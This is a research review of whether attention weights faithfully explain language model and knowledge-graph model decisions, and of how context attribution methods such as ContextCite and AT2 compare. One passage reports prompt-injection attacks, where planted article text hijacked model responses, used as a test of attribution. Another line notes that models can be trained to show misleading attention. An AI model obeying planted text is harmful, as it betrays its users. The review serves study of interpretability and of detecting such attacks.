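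One experiment compared removing the sentence with the highest weight and removing a random one. Across four datasets, in 7.6 to 12.2% of cases, removing the top sentence changed the decision but removing the random one didn't. The reverse happened in about 1 to 3%. The highest weight therefore gave some indication of which sentence affected the decision, but in 84 to 90% of cases neither removal changed it.

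That last figure isn't strong evidence against attention as an explanation. As Serrano and Smith point out, several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to show the topic. Jain and Vedam found the same difficulty with pairs of supporting passages.

To get around this, Serrano and Smith removed sentences or words one after another until the decision changed. If a ranking puts the important items first, the decision should change early. Ranking by attention usually changed it sooner than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often changed it much sooner still. For every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was. In models without an encoder, attention did as well as gradients or better.

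The value vectors probably explain much of the difference. The gradient for a weight depends on the item's value vector and on whether that vector points towards the decision, but the weight itself reflects neither. Multiplying the gradient by the weight approximates the push towards an answer, as listed in the earlier bridge table. Serrano and Smith also ranked items by this product, which often took slightly fewer removals than ranking by the gradient alone. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, a milder verdict than Jain and Wallace's.

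### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made two objections to the experiments with substituted weights.

They argue that an explanation needn't be unique. The classifiers reduce a whole text to a single number, and the average film review in the data has 179 words, so many different weightings will give nearly the same number. Brunner and colleagues described this freedom mathematically. The existence of other weightings doesn't show that the one the model computed is false or meaningless.

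Their other objection is that the substituted weights don't belong to any trained model. A model computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with everything else. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights for each text separately, so there may be no single model that would produce all the substitutes. (Jain and Wallace themselves acknowledge that the trained attention layer might consider these weights unlikely.)

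Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests, which they ran on the classification tasks but not on question answering. The table gives F1 scores for the four datasets they kept throughout. The word-by-word network in the lower rows processes each word without its context.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
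| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word, the recurrent model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, the altered copy's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

**Equal weights.** They trained the recurrent model with every word's weight fixed at the same value. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. If a task doesn't need learned attention, shuffling the weights will change little, and the result is not evidence of whether attention explains predictions elsewhere. They therefore dropped both datasets. The loss was almost as small for short film reviews, which they kept as a borderline case.

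Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model eight more times from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary by chance. For short film reviews the weights hardly varied, so the substitute weights that Jain and Wallace had found really were unusual. For patients without diabetes the weights varied a great deal, which makes the substitutes less remarkable. But if equally good models can attend to quite different words, then at best the weights explain one particular model, and are little evidence of which words the task requires.

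**Weights as a guide.** They gave the recurrent model's weights to the word-by-word network, which did better with them than with weights it learned itself. With the borrowed weights, it also did better on all four datasets than the recurrent model did with equal weights. The recurrent model's learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task.

Finally, they trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending differently. Unlike the substituted weights, this model's attention weights came from one set of parameters that had to work for every text. When training didn't reward the copy for attending differently, its weights stayed close to the original's, with an average divergence of 0.04 to 0.10. When training did, the divergence could reach 0.41 to 0.51 with no meaningful loss of F1 on any of the four datasets. For long film reviews,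 one copy had an F1 of 0.905 with a divergence of 0.615, not far from the maximum of 0.69.

This partly supports Jain and Wallace. A properly trained model can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights, although usually not as different as those they found for each text separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter admit that this should concern anyone who expects attention to provide the one true explanation.

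They put more emphasis on how badly the copy's weights guided the word-by-word network. On both kinds of film review, the network did worse with those weights than with equal weights, which they take as evidence that the original weights capture something the altered ones lack. The anaemia records were an exception, perhaps because they contain a few telling words and the copy's weights had moved less from the originals.

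That is true, but it may not be about faithfulness. A recurrent encoder can carry information from "waste" to the position of "was", where the model can attend to it. Those weights would correctly show where this model got its information, even though they would be useless to a network that processes each word separately. The guide test shows that ordinary attention tends to find informative words, which is a separate question from whether the weights describe the model that produced them. The two questions were also separate when Llama 2's attention identified good citations for answers that Qwen2 had written.

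### Which premises each side rejects

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the agreement premise and find Jain and Wallace's reported correlations convincing. Their reply therefore does not dispute half of the original argument, at least for recurrent encoders.

Others rejected the premise that attention should agree with other explanation methods. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, describes a 2021 comparison by Neely and colleagues of attention with five established explanation methods. The methods agreed only slightly, even with one another. If sound methods disagree with one another, attention's disagreement with them is weak evidence against it. Chaszczewicz argues that the test assumes one of the methods is nearly ideal.

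This objection is stronger against gradients than against leave-one-out. A gradient estimates a word's importance, and the quality of that estimate is open to dispute, whereas leave-one-out measures the effect of actually deleting the word. If attention doesn't match that measurement, it doesn't track that kind of influence, however one defines explanation. Single deletions have their own faults, as the paired passages show, but a disagreement between them and attention is still informative.

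The two sides' views on whether an explanation must be unique depend partly on what they want from it. Wiegreffe and Pinter reject this requirement for plausible explanations, since several can be convincing at once. They see value in looking for alternatives to faithful explanations, as long as the alternatives come from a coherently trained model.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assume that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions about similar inputs, so its explanations should be similar too. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that models that make the same predictions reason the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse either assumption, and the second looks especially doubtful for retrieved knowledge. One model can get the answer "1932" from a passage while another gets it from memory. If their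 attention weights differ, each set could accurately explain its own model.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think the argument can't end while both sides treat faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies what the model does, so someone can always find a case where it goes wrong. They suggest asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or even for a given kind of input.

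They also insist that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need one. One of the more encouraging results in the survey by Bibal and colleagues is that annotators largely agreed, in 200 examples, about whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction. Because this result rests on human judgment, it is evidence only of plausibility. The survey also reports that developers can train models to show misleading attention, so a convincing heat map may not be faithful.

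### From one attention layer to hundreds of heads

The 2019 experiments used small recurrent classifiers in which all of the model's information about a text passed through one final weighted average. A language model has hundreds of attention heads or more, along with other components that store and transform information, so the original numerical results don't carry over directly. In the early follow-up research that Bibal and colleagues review, most experiments still used recurrent or other small networks, and few examined attention as explanation in models with multiple heads.

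The survey suggests that the task matters. Vashishth and colleagues reported in 2019 that attention over a single text, as in judging a review, acts much like a gate and doesn't explain the model's reasoning. When the model compares two texts, as in translation or inference, changing the learned weights does much more damage, and the weights correlate with measures of importance. Answering a question from retrieved passages is a task of the second kind, but Jain and Wallace's question-answering results fit this pattern only partly. The correlations were among the lowest they found, but Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the answers to questions about news were considerably harder to preserve when the weights were shuffled.

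Later surveys didn't settle the dispute. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) expected no resolution soon, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still warns that attention scores may not identify explanations, but adds that methods combining them with gradients generally do better than attention alone. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) also treats the weights as one part of an explanation.

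Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) applied the agreement test to language models in *Surrogate Fidelity*, and average attention did very badly. Using BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how far each model's answer moved towards "true" or "false". They then tried to predict these shifts from an open model's attention to each sentence, averaged over all its layers and heads. Attention typically explained 0.2% of the variance in the shifts, and never more than 4.2%. By contrast, one model's shifts typically explained 45% of the variance in another's.

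The comparison is harsher than it needs to be. It mostly compares attention in one model with effects in another. Also, a sentence's effect can be positive or negative, since it can push the answer towards "true" or "false", but an attention weight can't be negative. If sentences pushed equally often and equally hard in both directions, even a perfect measure of the size of each effect would explain none of the variance.

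The instructions in the prompt may also have distorted the result. Chlenski and colleagues measured how much each removal changed a model's internal state as well. This change explained 10.8% of the variance in the size of another model's effects over the whole prompt, but 42.5% over the passage's sentences alone. Attention might also explain more under this restriction, especially because the first instruction probably contains the attention sink. The result is therefore good evidence against inferring influence from a plain average of attention over the whole prompt, but weaker evidence about attention to the passages alone.

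The method of pooling the heads matters too. In the same models, attention rollout and the plain average were almost unrelated, sharing at most 5.4% of their variance. Since both count as "attention", asking whether attention in general agrees with other measures no longer makes sense. The agreement premise still applies, but only as a test of a particular way of turning thousands of weights into one number.

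Some ways of using attention as an explanation are much better than others. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry used removal experiments to learn how much to count each attention head, and their method performed about as well as many direct removals. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports strong results with a single well-chosen head when the answer is a phrase copied from the text.

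Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights has a modern counterpart that helps to explain why averages do badly. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) describes language models in which some heads use a fixed pattern of weights, whatever the text. Fixing a quarter, a half and three quarters of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 0.2%, 0.7% and 2.6%. These were heads whose weights varied little to begin with, and choosing them at random nearly doubled the loss for a quarter of the heads. A head that can do its job with fixed weights can't reveal much about a particular passage, but it counts as much as any other in a plain average. (Perplexity on ordinary text is a broad measure, so it could also hide some damage to a rarer skill such as looking up a fact.)

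*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) adds newer evidence on random starts. It compares 50 training runs (ten at each of five model sizes) of Pythia, a family of small open language models. After correcting for position, it measures how closely the attention each token receives in one run matches the average of the other nine. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.78 for the smallest models, with 14 million parameters, and about 0.95 for those with 160 million. This makes it hard to dismiss attention weights as arbitrary, but it doesn't make them explanations. Chlenski and colleagues found that average attention was also very similar across their open models, with a typical shared variance of 90%, although those models differed considerably in which sentences affected their answers.

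The uniqueness premise is harder to apply to a model with many attention heads. Each head's weights can vary somewhat without changing the output, and other heads may compensate for a change in one of them, so different weights that give the same output are even easier to find. Finding them also proves less, because an unchanged answer may show only that other heads compensated, not that the altered head's original weights misrepresented what it was doing.

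Pooling also means that the same heat map can go with different answers, a problem the single-head classifiers didn't have. Jain and Wallace worried about the opposite, that different heat maps could go with the same answer. Suppose one head gives passage A 0.9 of its weight and passage B 0.1, while a second head does the reverse. The average is 0.5 for each passage. If the two heads swap their weights, the average stays the same, but the output can change because each head has its own value vectors.

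An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing the attention while the model runs, confirming that it changed, and measuring the effect on the output. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did this in small language models and found that giving 16 to 24% more attention to words such as "of" and "the" mostly failed to improve predictions. But those words carry little of an answer's content, so the result leaves open what would happen if the extra attention went to a passage containing the evidence.

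## Whether the content of an attended fact matters

Jain and Wallace changed a model's attention weights and kept the input text the same. One can also leave the model unchanged and falsify the facts it attends to. If the answers stay right, they didn't depend on the true content of those facts, however much weight the facts had.

The best-known experiment of this kind used models that read a knowledge graph, which stores facts as pairs of concepts linked by a named relation. ConceptNet, which the Knowledgeable Reader also used, is one such graph.

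### Attention over paths

In *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020) presented paths through a knowledge graph as evidence for an answer. For a question about a child sitting at a desk, the path for the answer "schoolroom" is child – at location – classroom – synonym – schoolroom.

Their system answers multiple-choice questions. For each option, it extracts the part of ConceptNet around the concepts in the question and the option. A text encoder such as BERT turns the question and option into a vector $s$, and a graph encoder turns the extracted facts into another vector. A small network computes a score from the two vectors, and the system picks the option with the highest score. The text vector alone is often enough to get the answer right.

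The relation network (RN) is the simpler of the two graph encoders relevant here. For each fact that directly links a question concept to an option concept, it computes a vector from the two concepts and their relation. Attention then takes a weighted average of these vectors, with one weight per fact.

MHGRN, the encoder that Feng and colleagues designed, also handles longer paths. Because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length, it doesn't encode each path separately. It builds the weight of a path through relations $r_1,\dots,r_k$ out of smaller scores:

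$$\alpha \propto \exp\Big(E_{\text{first}} + E_{\text{last}} + \sum_{t=1}^{k} R(r_t) + \sum_{t=2}^{k} P(r_{t-1}, r_t)\Big).$$

Here $E_{\text{first}}$ and $E_{\text{last}}$ are learned scores for the types of the path's first and last concepts, $R$ scores each relation, and $P$ scores each pair of neighbouring relations. A concept's type is "in the question", "in the option" or "neither". All the scores except $P$ also depend on $s$. The weights of all paths of one length that end at the same concept sum to one. Further attention steps then assign weights to the path lengths and to the option's concepts. To give a reason for an answer, the system picks the option concept with the most weight, then the path length with the most weight, then the path with the largest $\alpha$.

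Under the formula, the names of the concepts on a path don't affect its weight. If the graph also contains the fact that desks are found in classrooms, the path from "desk" to "schoolroom" has the same weight as the path from "child", because the relations and types are the same, although the two paths deliver different vectors. Several paths can therefore tie for the highest weight.

Picking in stages can also miss the heaviest path. Suppose ten paths of length one share 0.55 of the weight evenly, and a single path of length two gets the other 0.45. The procedure would report one of the ten, which has a weight of 0.055.

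### Corrupting every fact

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, doubted that these models use facts in the way a person would. They trained RN and MHGRN on the true graph, froze them, corrupted every fact in the graph and measured accuracy again. They used four simple rules:

- Swap the relations of two randomly chosen facts.
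- Replace a fact's relation with the one that a separate scoring model rates least likely for its two concepts.
- Rewire a fact, so that it leads to a concept the first one has no link to.
- Delete facts, until only ten remain in the whole graph.

They also trained a policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to replace relations in the graph. The policy chose among the relations that made the graph least plausible, and its reward was higher when the frozen model's answers stayed close to the correct ones. For example, it changed the fact that "handwritten" is an antonym of "print" into the nonsensical claim that "print" does not desire "handwritten". The scoring model's average rating of the graph's facts dropped from about 0.94 to 0.31 on CommonsenseQA and 0.25 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

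The table gives MHGRN's accuracy as a percentage. For the last three rows, Raman and colleagues left the graph unchanged and replaced vectors inside the model.

| Condition | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 57.21 | 68.00 |
| No graph (separate model) | 53.41 | 62.00 |
| Learned policy | 55.52 | 67.70 |
| Relations swapped | 53.42 | 67.30 |
| Relations replaced by unlikely ones | 52.22 | 67.60 |
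| Facts rewired | 52.22 | 67.00 |
| Facts deleted | 51.00 | 67.60 |
| Graph vector set to zero | 53.99 | 66.40 |
| Random graph vector | 52.48 | 65.90 |
| Random concept and relation vectors | 54.03 | 64.85 |

With the policy's false relations, MHGRN kept 95% of its gain over the model without a graph on OpenBookQA and 56% on CommonsenseQA. RN's results were similar, with accuracy falling from 56.87 to 55.21 on CommonsenseQA and rising from 66.80 to 67.30 on OpenBookQA.

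Two recommender systems that attend over a graph of facts about songs or films were even less sensitive. On film data, one of them, RippleNet, scored 97.46 with the true graph, 97.25 under the policy and 91.30 without a graph. (The score is the percentage of cases in which the system ranks an item the user chose above one the user didn't.)

Raman and colleagues then asked three people to rate MHGRN's top path for each answer option, using questions the model had answered correctly. They rated usability, meaning relevance to the question and the option, on a scale from 0 to 1. Paths from the true graph averaged 0.081 on CommonsenseQA and 0.111 on OpenBookQA. Paths from the corrupted graph scored about the same, at 0.115 and 0.100.

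These ratings are rough because the raters agreed only slightly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement) and also rated paths to wrong options, which would probably look less relevant. The ratings are also evidence only of plausibility. But the top path was supposed to be something a person could check, and most of the top paths rated did not help with that.

### Why accuracy survived

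The simplest explanation, that the models don't use the graph, is nearly right on OpenBookQA. Deleting almost every fact lowered MHGRN's score by only 0.4 points, and with the graph vector set to zero it still scored 4.4 points higher than the model without a graph. That lead must come from some effect of training with a graph, or from chance differences between training runs, because a zeroed vector carries no facts. In *SalKG* (2021), Chan, Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger text encoder and several random starts, and MHGRN averaged 68.87 with the graph and 68.73 without it. The OpenBookQA results are therefore weak evidence of how a model uses facts, even though they are the most striking, because MHGRN made so little use of facts there.

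On CommonsenseQA the models did draw something from the graph. All four simple rules erased MHGRN's gain, and so did the random vectors.

The models may have used the pattern of links without using what the links mean. That fits RippleNet on the film data, where swapping relations changed nothing and rewiring cut the score from 97.46 to 93.42. The result for KGCN, the other recommender, was stranger. Deleting its links removed the gain, but redirecting them at random did hardly any harm, so the gain seems to have depended on having links, but not on whether they were true. The explanation fails for MHGRN on CommonsenseQA, where swapping relations did about as much damage as rewiring.

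The policy's relations were also false, but they preserved over half the gain, probably because the policy was rewarded for accuracy. MHGRN's weights depend on relation labels, so such a policy can search for false labels that the frozen model happens to treat like the true ones. The result shows that a graph can work for the model without making sense to a person, which is already a problem for anyone who wants to read the top path as a reason.

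Some evidence supports a third possibility, that the models use meaning but tolerate noise. When Raman and colleagues replaced increasing numbers of relations with unlikely ones, MHGRN's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell to the no-graph level only after about 60% of the facts had been changed. They also noticed that some of ConceptNet's labels are wrong, and that a replacement occasionally corrected one. A model can tolerate this noise and still use the facts' meaning, because the remaining true facts can make up for the false ones. But noise tolerance does not explain the policy's result well, because the policy could change any fact.

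None of this tests the top path specifically. Raman and colleagues corrupted the whole graph at once, so the experiment can't show whether a false fact does more damage when it has a large weight.

### Counting links

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used pruning in *GNN is a Counter?* to investigate what, if anything, the models got from ConceptNet. They trained MHGRN and two similar models with a method that removes unneeded parameters, and accuracy did not fall. In all three, the vectors that identify the concepts were dispensable, but the parts that encode the types of relations and concepts were much harder to remove.

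In QA-GNN, the most accurate of the three, the pruning also removed much of the layers that compute queries and keys, and less of the layer that computes values. In the final attention step, which pools the graph into one vector, it could remove the queries and keys entirely. The attention weights of such a step explain little if the model works as well without learning them.

Wang and colleagues then built a much smaller graph encoder. It gives each link a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the link's relation and the types of the two concepts it joins, and adds these numbers across the graph. The encoder can detect that an option has two "at location" links to concepts in the question, but not what those concepts are. It has about 3,000 learned parameters, compared with 547,000 for MHGRN, and scored 74.48% on CommonsenseQA. MHGRN scored 71.11%, QA-GNN 73.41% and the text encoder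 alone 68.69%. An even simpler version, which counts the links of each kind and feeds the counts to a small network, scored 74.13%.

This suggests an explanation that combines structure and meaning. The kind of relation matters, which is why swapping relations hurt performance, but as a statistic about an answer option. CommonsenseQA builds its questions from ConceptNet, so such statistics may also reflect how the questions were written.

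If counting is enough to beat MHGRN on this benchmark, MHGRN's accuracy there is no evidence that it follows the reasoning along a path. But the counter's success doesn't prove that MHGRN itself counts. Replacing MHGRN's concept and relation vectors with random ones hurt its performance, and a frozen model can depend on vectors that a retrained one would learn to do without.

Like Mihaylov and Frank, Chan and colleagues suspected in *SalKG* that attention has to be taught which facts are useful, so they made labels to teach it. A coarse label records whether the graph as a whole makes the right answer more likely. Fine labels mark the 10% of concepts or paths that help the model most, judged by gradients or by removing them one at a time. When they gave MHGRN the correct labels even at test time, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 73.33% to as much as 98.63%. This is a generous upper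 bound, because making the labels requires the right answer and the labels can reveal it.

Models that had to predict the labels gained far less. With the same text encoder, MHGRN averaged 73.14% with ordinary training and 73.64% with coarse labels. Fine labels alone reduced the average to 70.00%. Chan and colleagues attribute this drop to questions for which the graph is useless, where fine labels still push the model to attend to something. RN improved from 71.37% to 74.13% with both kinds of label. Deciding whether to consult the graph at all, as Yang and Mitchell's sentinel did for each word, seems to have been at least as important as choosing among its facts.

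Other systems show the same insensitivity. In *KG4RecEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a range of recommenders on four datasets and found that removing the graph, or filling it with random falsehoods, did not necessarily lower accuracy. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) reports that across 12 datasets, random facts did about as well as matched ones in most systems that add graph facts to a language model.

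### False facts given to language models

Newer systems retrieve part of a graph and put its facts into a language model's prompt as text. In these systems, false content can clearly change the answer. In *GRACE*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model 4,028 questions, each with several versions of the graph and the same four answer options for every version. For a question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris, the intact graph leads to the euro and a falsified one leads to the French franc.

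With intact graphs, the model chose the right answer for 60.90% of the questions. With falsified graphs, it chose the false answer that the graph implied for 42.38%. Raman and colleagues had measured only whether answers stayed correct. Checking for the implied false answer is a better test of whether the model uses the graph, because a model that answers from memory will still be right, and one that the false facts only disrupt will spread its errors across the wrong answers.

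Another of their results shows how much the first kind of test can miss. A classifier withheld the graph for the roughly two thirds of questions that it predicted the model could answer unaided. Accuracy with intact graphs barely changed (59.53%), but the model now followed only 32.72% of the falsified ones. So for many of the questions where the graph was withheld, the model had been sensitive to the graph's content even though it didn't need the graph to answer correctly.

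The model might also have picked whichever option the graph named, without reading the relation, much as the word "head" alone may have helped the Knowledgeable Reader. Adding other entities of the right type, such as a country's former currency, lowered accuracy only to 59.29%, which is mild evidence against this. Another version cut the path to the answer, and the model correctly chose "insufficient information" for 54.57% of the questions. But about 99% of the cut graphs contained the words "Unknown entity", which were an obvious clue.

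*MissDiag* (2026) found that losing facts next to the answer did the most consistent damage, while losing context around the question's concepts could be harmless or even helpful. In *ARIA* (2026), a materials science system, the most damaging corruption was reversing a relation, such as changing "enables" to "inhibits", because it produced wrong answers where a missing fact would have produced none.

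*Graph Evidence Is Not Enough* (2026) tested language models that receive a graph as a series of special tokens. Shuffling these tokens keeps their content but destroys their organisation. The scores are percentages of exactly correct outputs.

| Domain | Readable graph | No graph | Shuffled graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 57.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| PubMed | 52.0 | 19.5 | 51.3 |
| GoodReads | 76.6 | 9.8 | 34.2 |
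| DBLP | 34.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 |

In the biomedical domain, the graph hardly helps. On PubMed it helps enormously, but its order hardly matters, while on DBLP a shuffled graph is worse than no graph. The same kind of system can therefore ignore a graph, use its content without its organisation, or depend on both, and testing on one benchmark would have shown only one of these behaviours. *When Structure Doesn't Help* (2025) likewise found that structure had limited influence on language models that read graphs with text in their nodes.

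These experiments altered the facts without recording how much attention each one received. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) instead measured attention to unaltered facts. They gave Llama 2 7B 20 facts about films with each question, including those that link the question to its answer. For each response, they took the attention on the linking facts minus the attention on everything else, averaged over all layers and heads.

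Wrong answers went with slightly *more* attention to the linking facts (0.18 standard deviations). Li and colleagues interpret this as relying too heavily on the shortest path, but it would be strange for that to cause errors on questions that need only one fact. Questions with several correct answers have more linking facts, which can raise the total attention to them and may also make the question harder.

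The measure was nearly useless for detecting wrong answers. Given one wrong and one right answer, it would rank the wrong one as more suspect 55.0% of the time for Llama 2 and 50.7% for Qwen2.5 7B, where guessing gives 50%. Comparing the model's internal states with the retrieved facts did so about 63% of the time for both. Heavy attention to the facts that contain the answer, at least when averaged over every head, barely predicts that the model will give that answer.

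## Predicting the effect of removing a candidate

Li and colleagues compared attention with whether the answer was right, which is a loose test because a model can be right or wrong for many reasons. A more direct test is to remove a candidate from the prompt, measure how much less likely the model is to give the same answer, and check whether the attention weights could have predicted the change. Chlenski and colleagues tried this with a plain average over all the heads, and it predicted almost nothing. The averaging seems to explain much of this failure, since attention weights can predict the effect of a removal well once the model has been trained to determine how much each head should count.

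### Scoring by removal

Suppose a prompt contains $d$ candidates. Let $v$ be a list of ones and zeros, with $v_i = 1$ if candidate $i$ is present and $v_i = 0$ if it is missing. Let $p(v)$ be the probability that the model then gives to its original answer. An attribution method gives each candidate a score $\tau_i$, which should reflect its influence. Researchers judge these scores with two standard measures.

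The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the answer's log probability when the $k$ candidates with the highest scores go:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(\text{all present}) - \log p(\text{top } k \text{ missing}).$$

If deleting A from the bridge prompt lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.9 to 0.3, any method that ranks A first has a top-1 drop of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, while a method that ranks the bus timetable first has a drop close to zero. Ding and colleagues measured a top-1 drop when they deleted the passage each method cited.

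The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores, including the low ones. A researcher removes many random sets of candidates, adds up the scores of those that remain each time, and treats the total as a prediction:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{p(v^{(j)})\big\}_j,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_i \tau_i v_i^{(j)}\big\}_j\Big).$$

Here $v^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th random removal and $\rho$ is the rank correlation, which is 1 if higher totals always go with higher probabilities. Adding up the scores assumes that a candidate has the same effect whatever else is in the prompt, which is false for duplicates.

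### ContextCite

The direct way to measure influence is to delete each candidate in turn, but this takes one run of the model per candidate. If every sentence is a candidate, that can mean hundreds of runs. Articles in TyDi QA, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, average 166 sentences, and the longest has 872. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found that a few dozen random deletions are usually enough. Their method has three steps.

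1. Delete each sentence with probability one half and record the probability of the original answer. Repeat this 32 times or more, with a new random selection each time.
2. Convert each probability $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value and therefore suit a linear fit better than probabilities do.
3. Fit the linear model
$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$
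with a penalty proportional to $\sum_i |w_i|$, which pushes most of the weights to zero. The weight $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$.

The penalty makes the small number of runs possible. A statement in an answer usually depends on a handful of sentences, and if $k$ of the $d$ sentences matter, the number of deletions needed grows in proportion to $k\log d$. For the same $k$, going from 100 sentences to 1,000 raises the number of deletions by only half. In one of the paper's examples, 32 deletions gave a good fit for a text of 98 sentences.

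Explaining an answer this way still takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it, although the runs can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in the answer. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists other ways to reduce computation, such as reusing cached results and running the removals on a stand-in model. It also studies how many runs are needed to guarantee a good estimate of every single-candidate effect.

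ContextCite does less well when many sentences matter. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes a test on conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 deletions. ContextCite found 41.6% of the marked sources, compared with 56.0% for a method based on attention and 59.3% for one that matches texts by meaning. *Tokengeist* attributes ContextCite's lower score to having fewer deletions than sentences, which forces the fit to return only a few non-zero weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because ContextCite did well with a worse ratio, 32 deletions for 98 sentences. More of the sentences probably mattered in the conversations. The marked sources also may not be the ones that influenced the model.

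Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with several methods that need less compute, on questions and news summaries. One of these methods averaged the attention weights over all heads and layers, then summed them within each sentence. It came close to ContextCite for Llama 3 8B but did quite poorly for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Attention rollout was less effective than the plain average. Anyone who had tested only Llama would have concluded that averaged attention is a decent measure of influence, and they could not have discovered the problem by looking at a heat map from Phi-3-mini.

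The top-$k$ drop and the LDS both define influence by removal, so they can't test whether removal is the right standard. One application in *ContextCite* comes closer to an independent check, because the cause was known in advance. The test articles contained text planted to take over the model's response, an attack known as prompt injection. With Llama 3 8B, 91 of 100 attacks succeeded, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of them. With Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of the attacks in one small set and 85% in another.

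ContextCite was probably correct in one case that looked like a failure. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester's death instead of the planted text. The model also refused without the planted text. These attacks show that influence and relevance can differ greatly, since planted text can determine the response without having any bearing on the question.

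### One coefficient per head

ContextCite has to repeat the removals for every answer. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues performed removals only during training, to teach a method called Attribution with Attention (AT2) to predict their effects from attention weights.

1. For each head $h$, average the attention weights over the tokens of the answer sentence $Y$, and sum them over the tokens of candidate $i$:
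$$a_{i,h} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t \in Y}\sum_{j \in i} \alpha^{h}_{t \to j}.$$
2. Give each head a coefficient $\theta_h$, the same for every prompt, and score the candidate by
$$\tau_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{i,h}.$$
3. Take 2,000 training examples. In each one, remove 32 random sets of candidates by blocking all attention to their tokens, and record the log-odds of the original answer.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining candidates correlate as closely as possible with those log-odds.
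5. For a new answer, read off the attention weights and apply the coefficients. This step needs no removals.

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so AT2 learns 1,024 coefficients, one per head. Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as taking the plain average, so any improvement comes from counting some heads more than others. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite would use on 2,000 answers at 32 runs each. After training, scoring an answer takes less than half as long as one run of the model.

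A question about an American football game illustrates why the heads need different coefficients. Phi-3.5-mini had to find Neil Rackers's shortest field goal, and its answer mentioned kicks of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to exactly these three numbers in the match report. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to parts of the report that seem unrelated to the answer. When the weights were averaged over all heads, an apparently arbitrary token scored highest.

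The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three question-answering datasets, including HotpotQA, with 400 examples from each. On both the top-5 drop and the LDS, AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient-based method. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each answer using many removals, as ContextCite does. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did quite poorly. That model's attention weights therefore contained useful information that averaging had obscured.

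AT2 gave similar results for a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. For this model, the candidates included sentences from its own reasoning.

Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions did about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned with single tokens as candidates also worked for sentences. However, the coefficients followed no common pattern across models. The large ones were concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly in the other two models, so a list of good heads for one model is little help with another.

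Cohen-Wang and colleagues also kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores for 4,000 HotpotQA questions and had the model answer again. The answers improved, and by more than when they chose the passages by averaged attention or by a linear fit to 32 removals.

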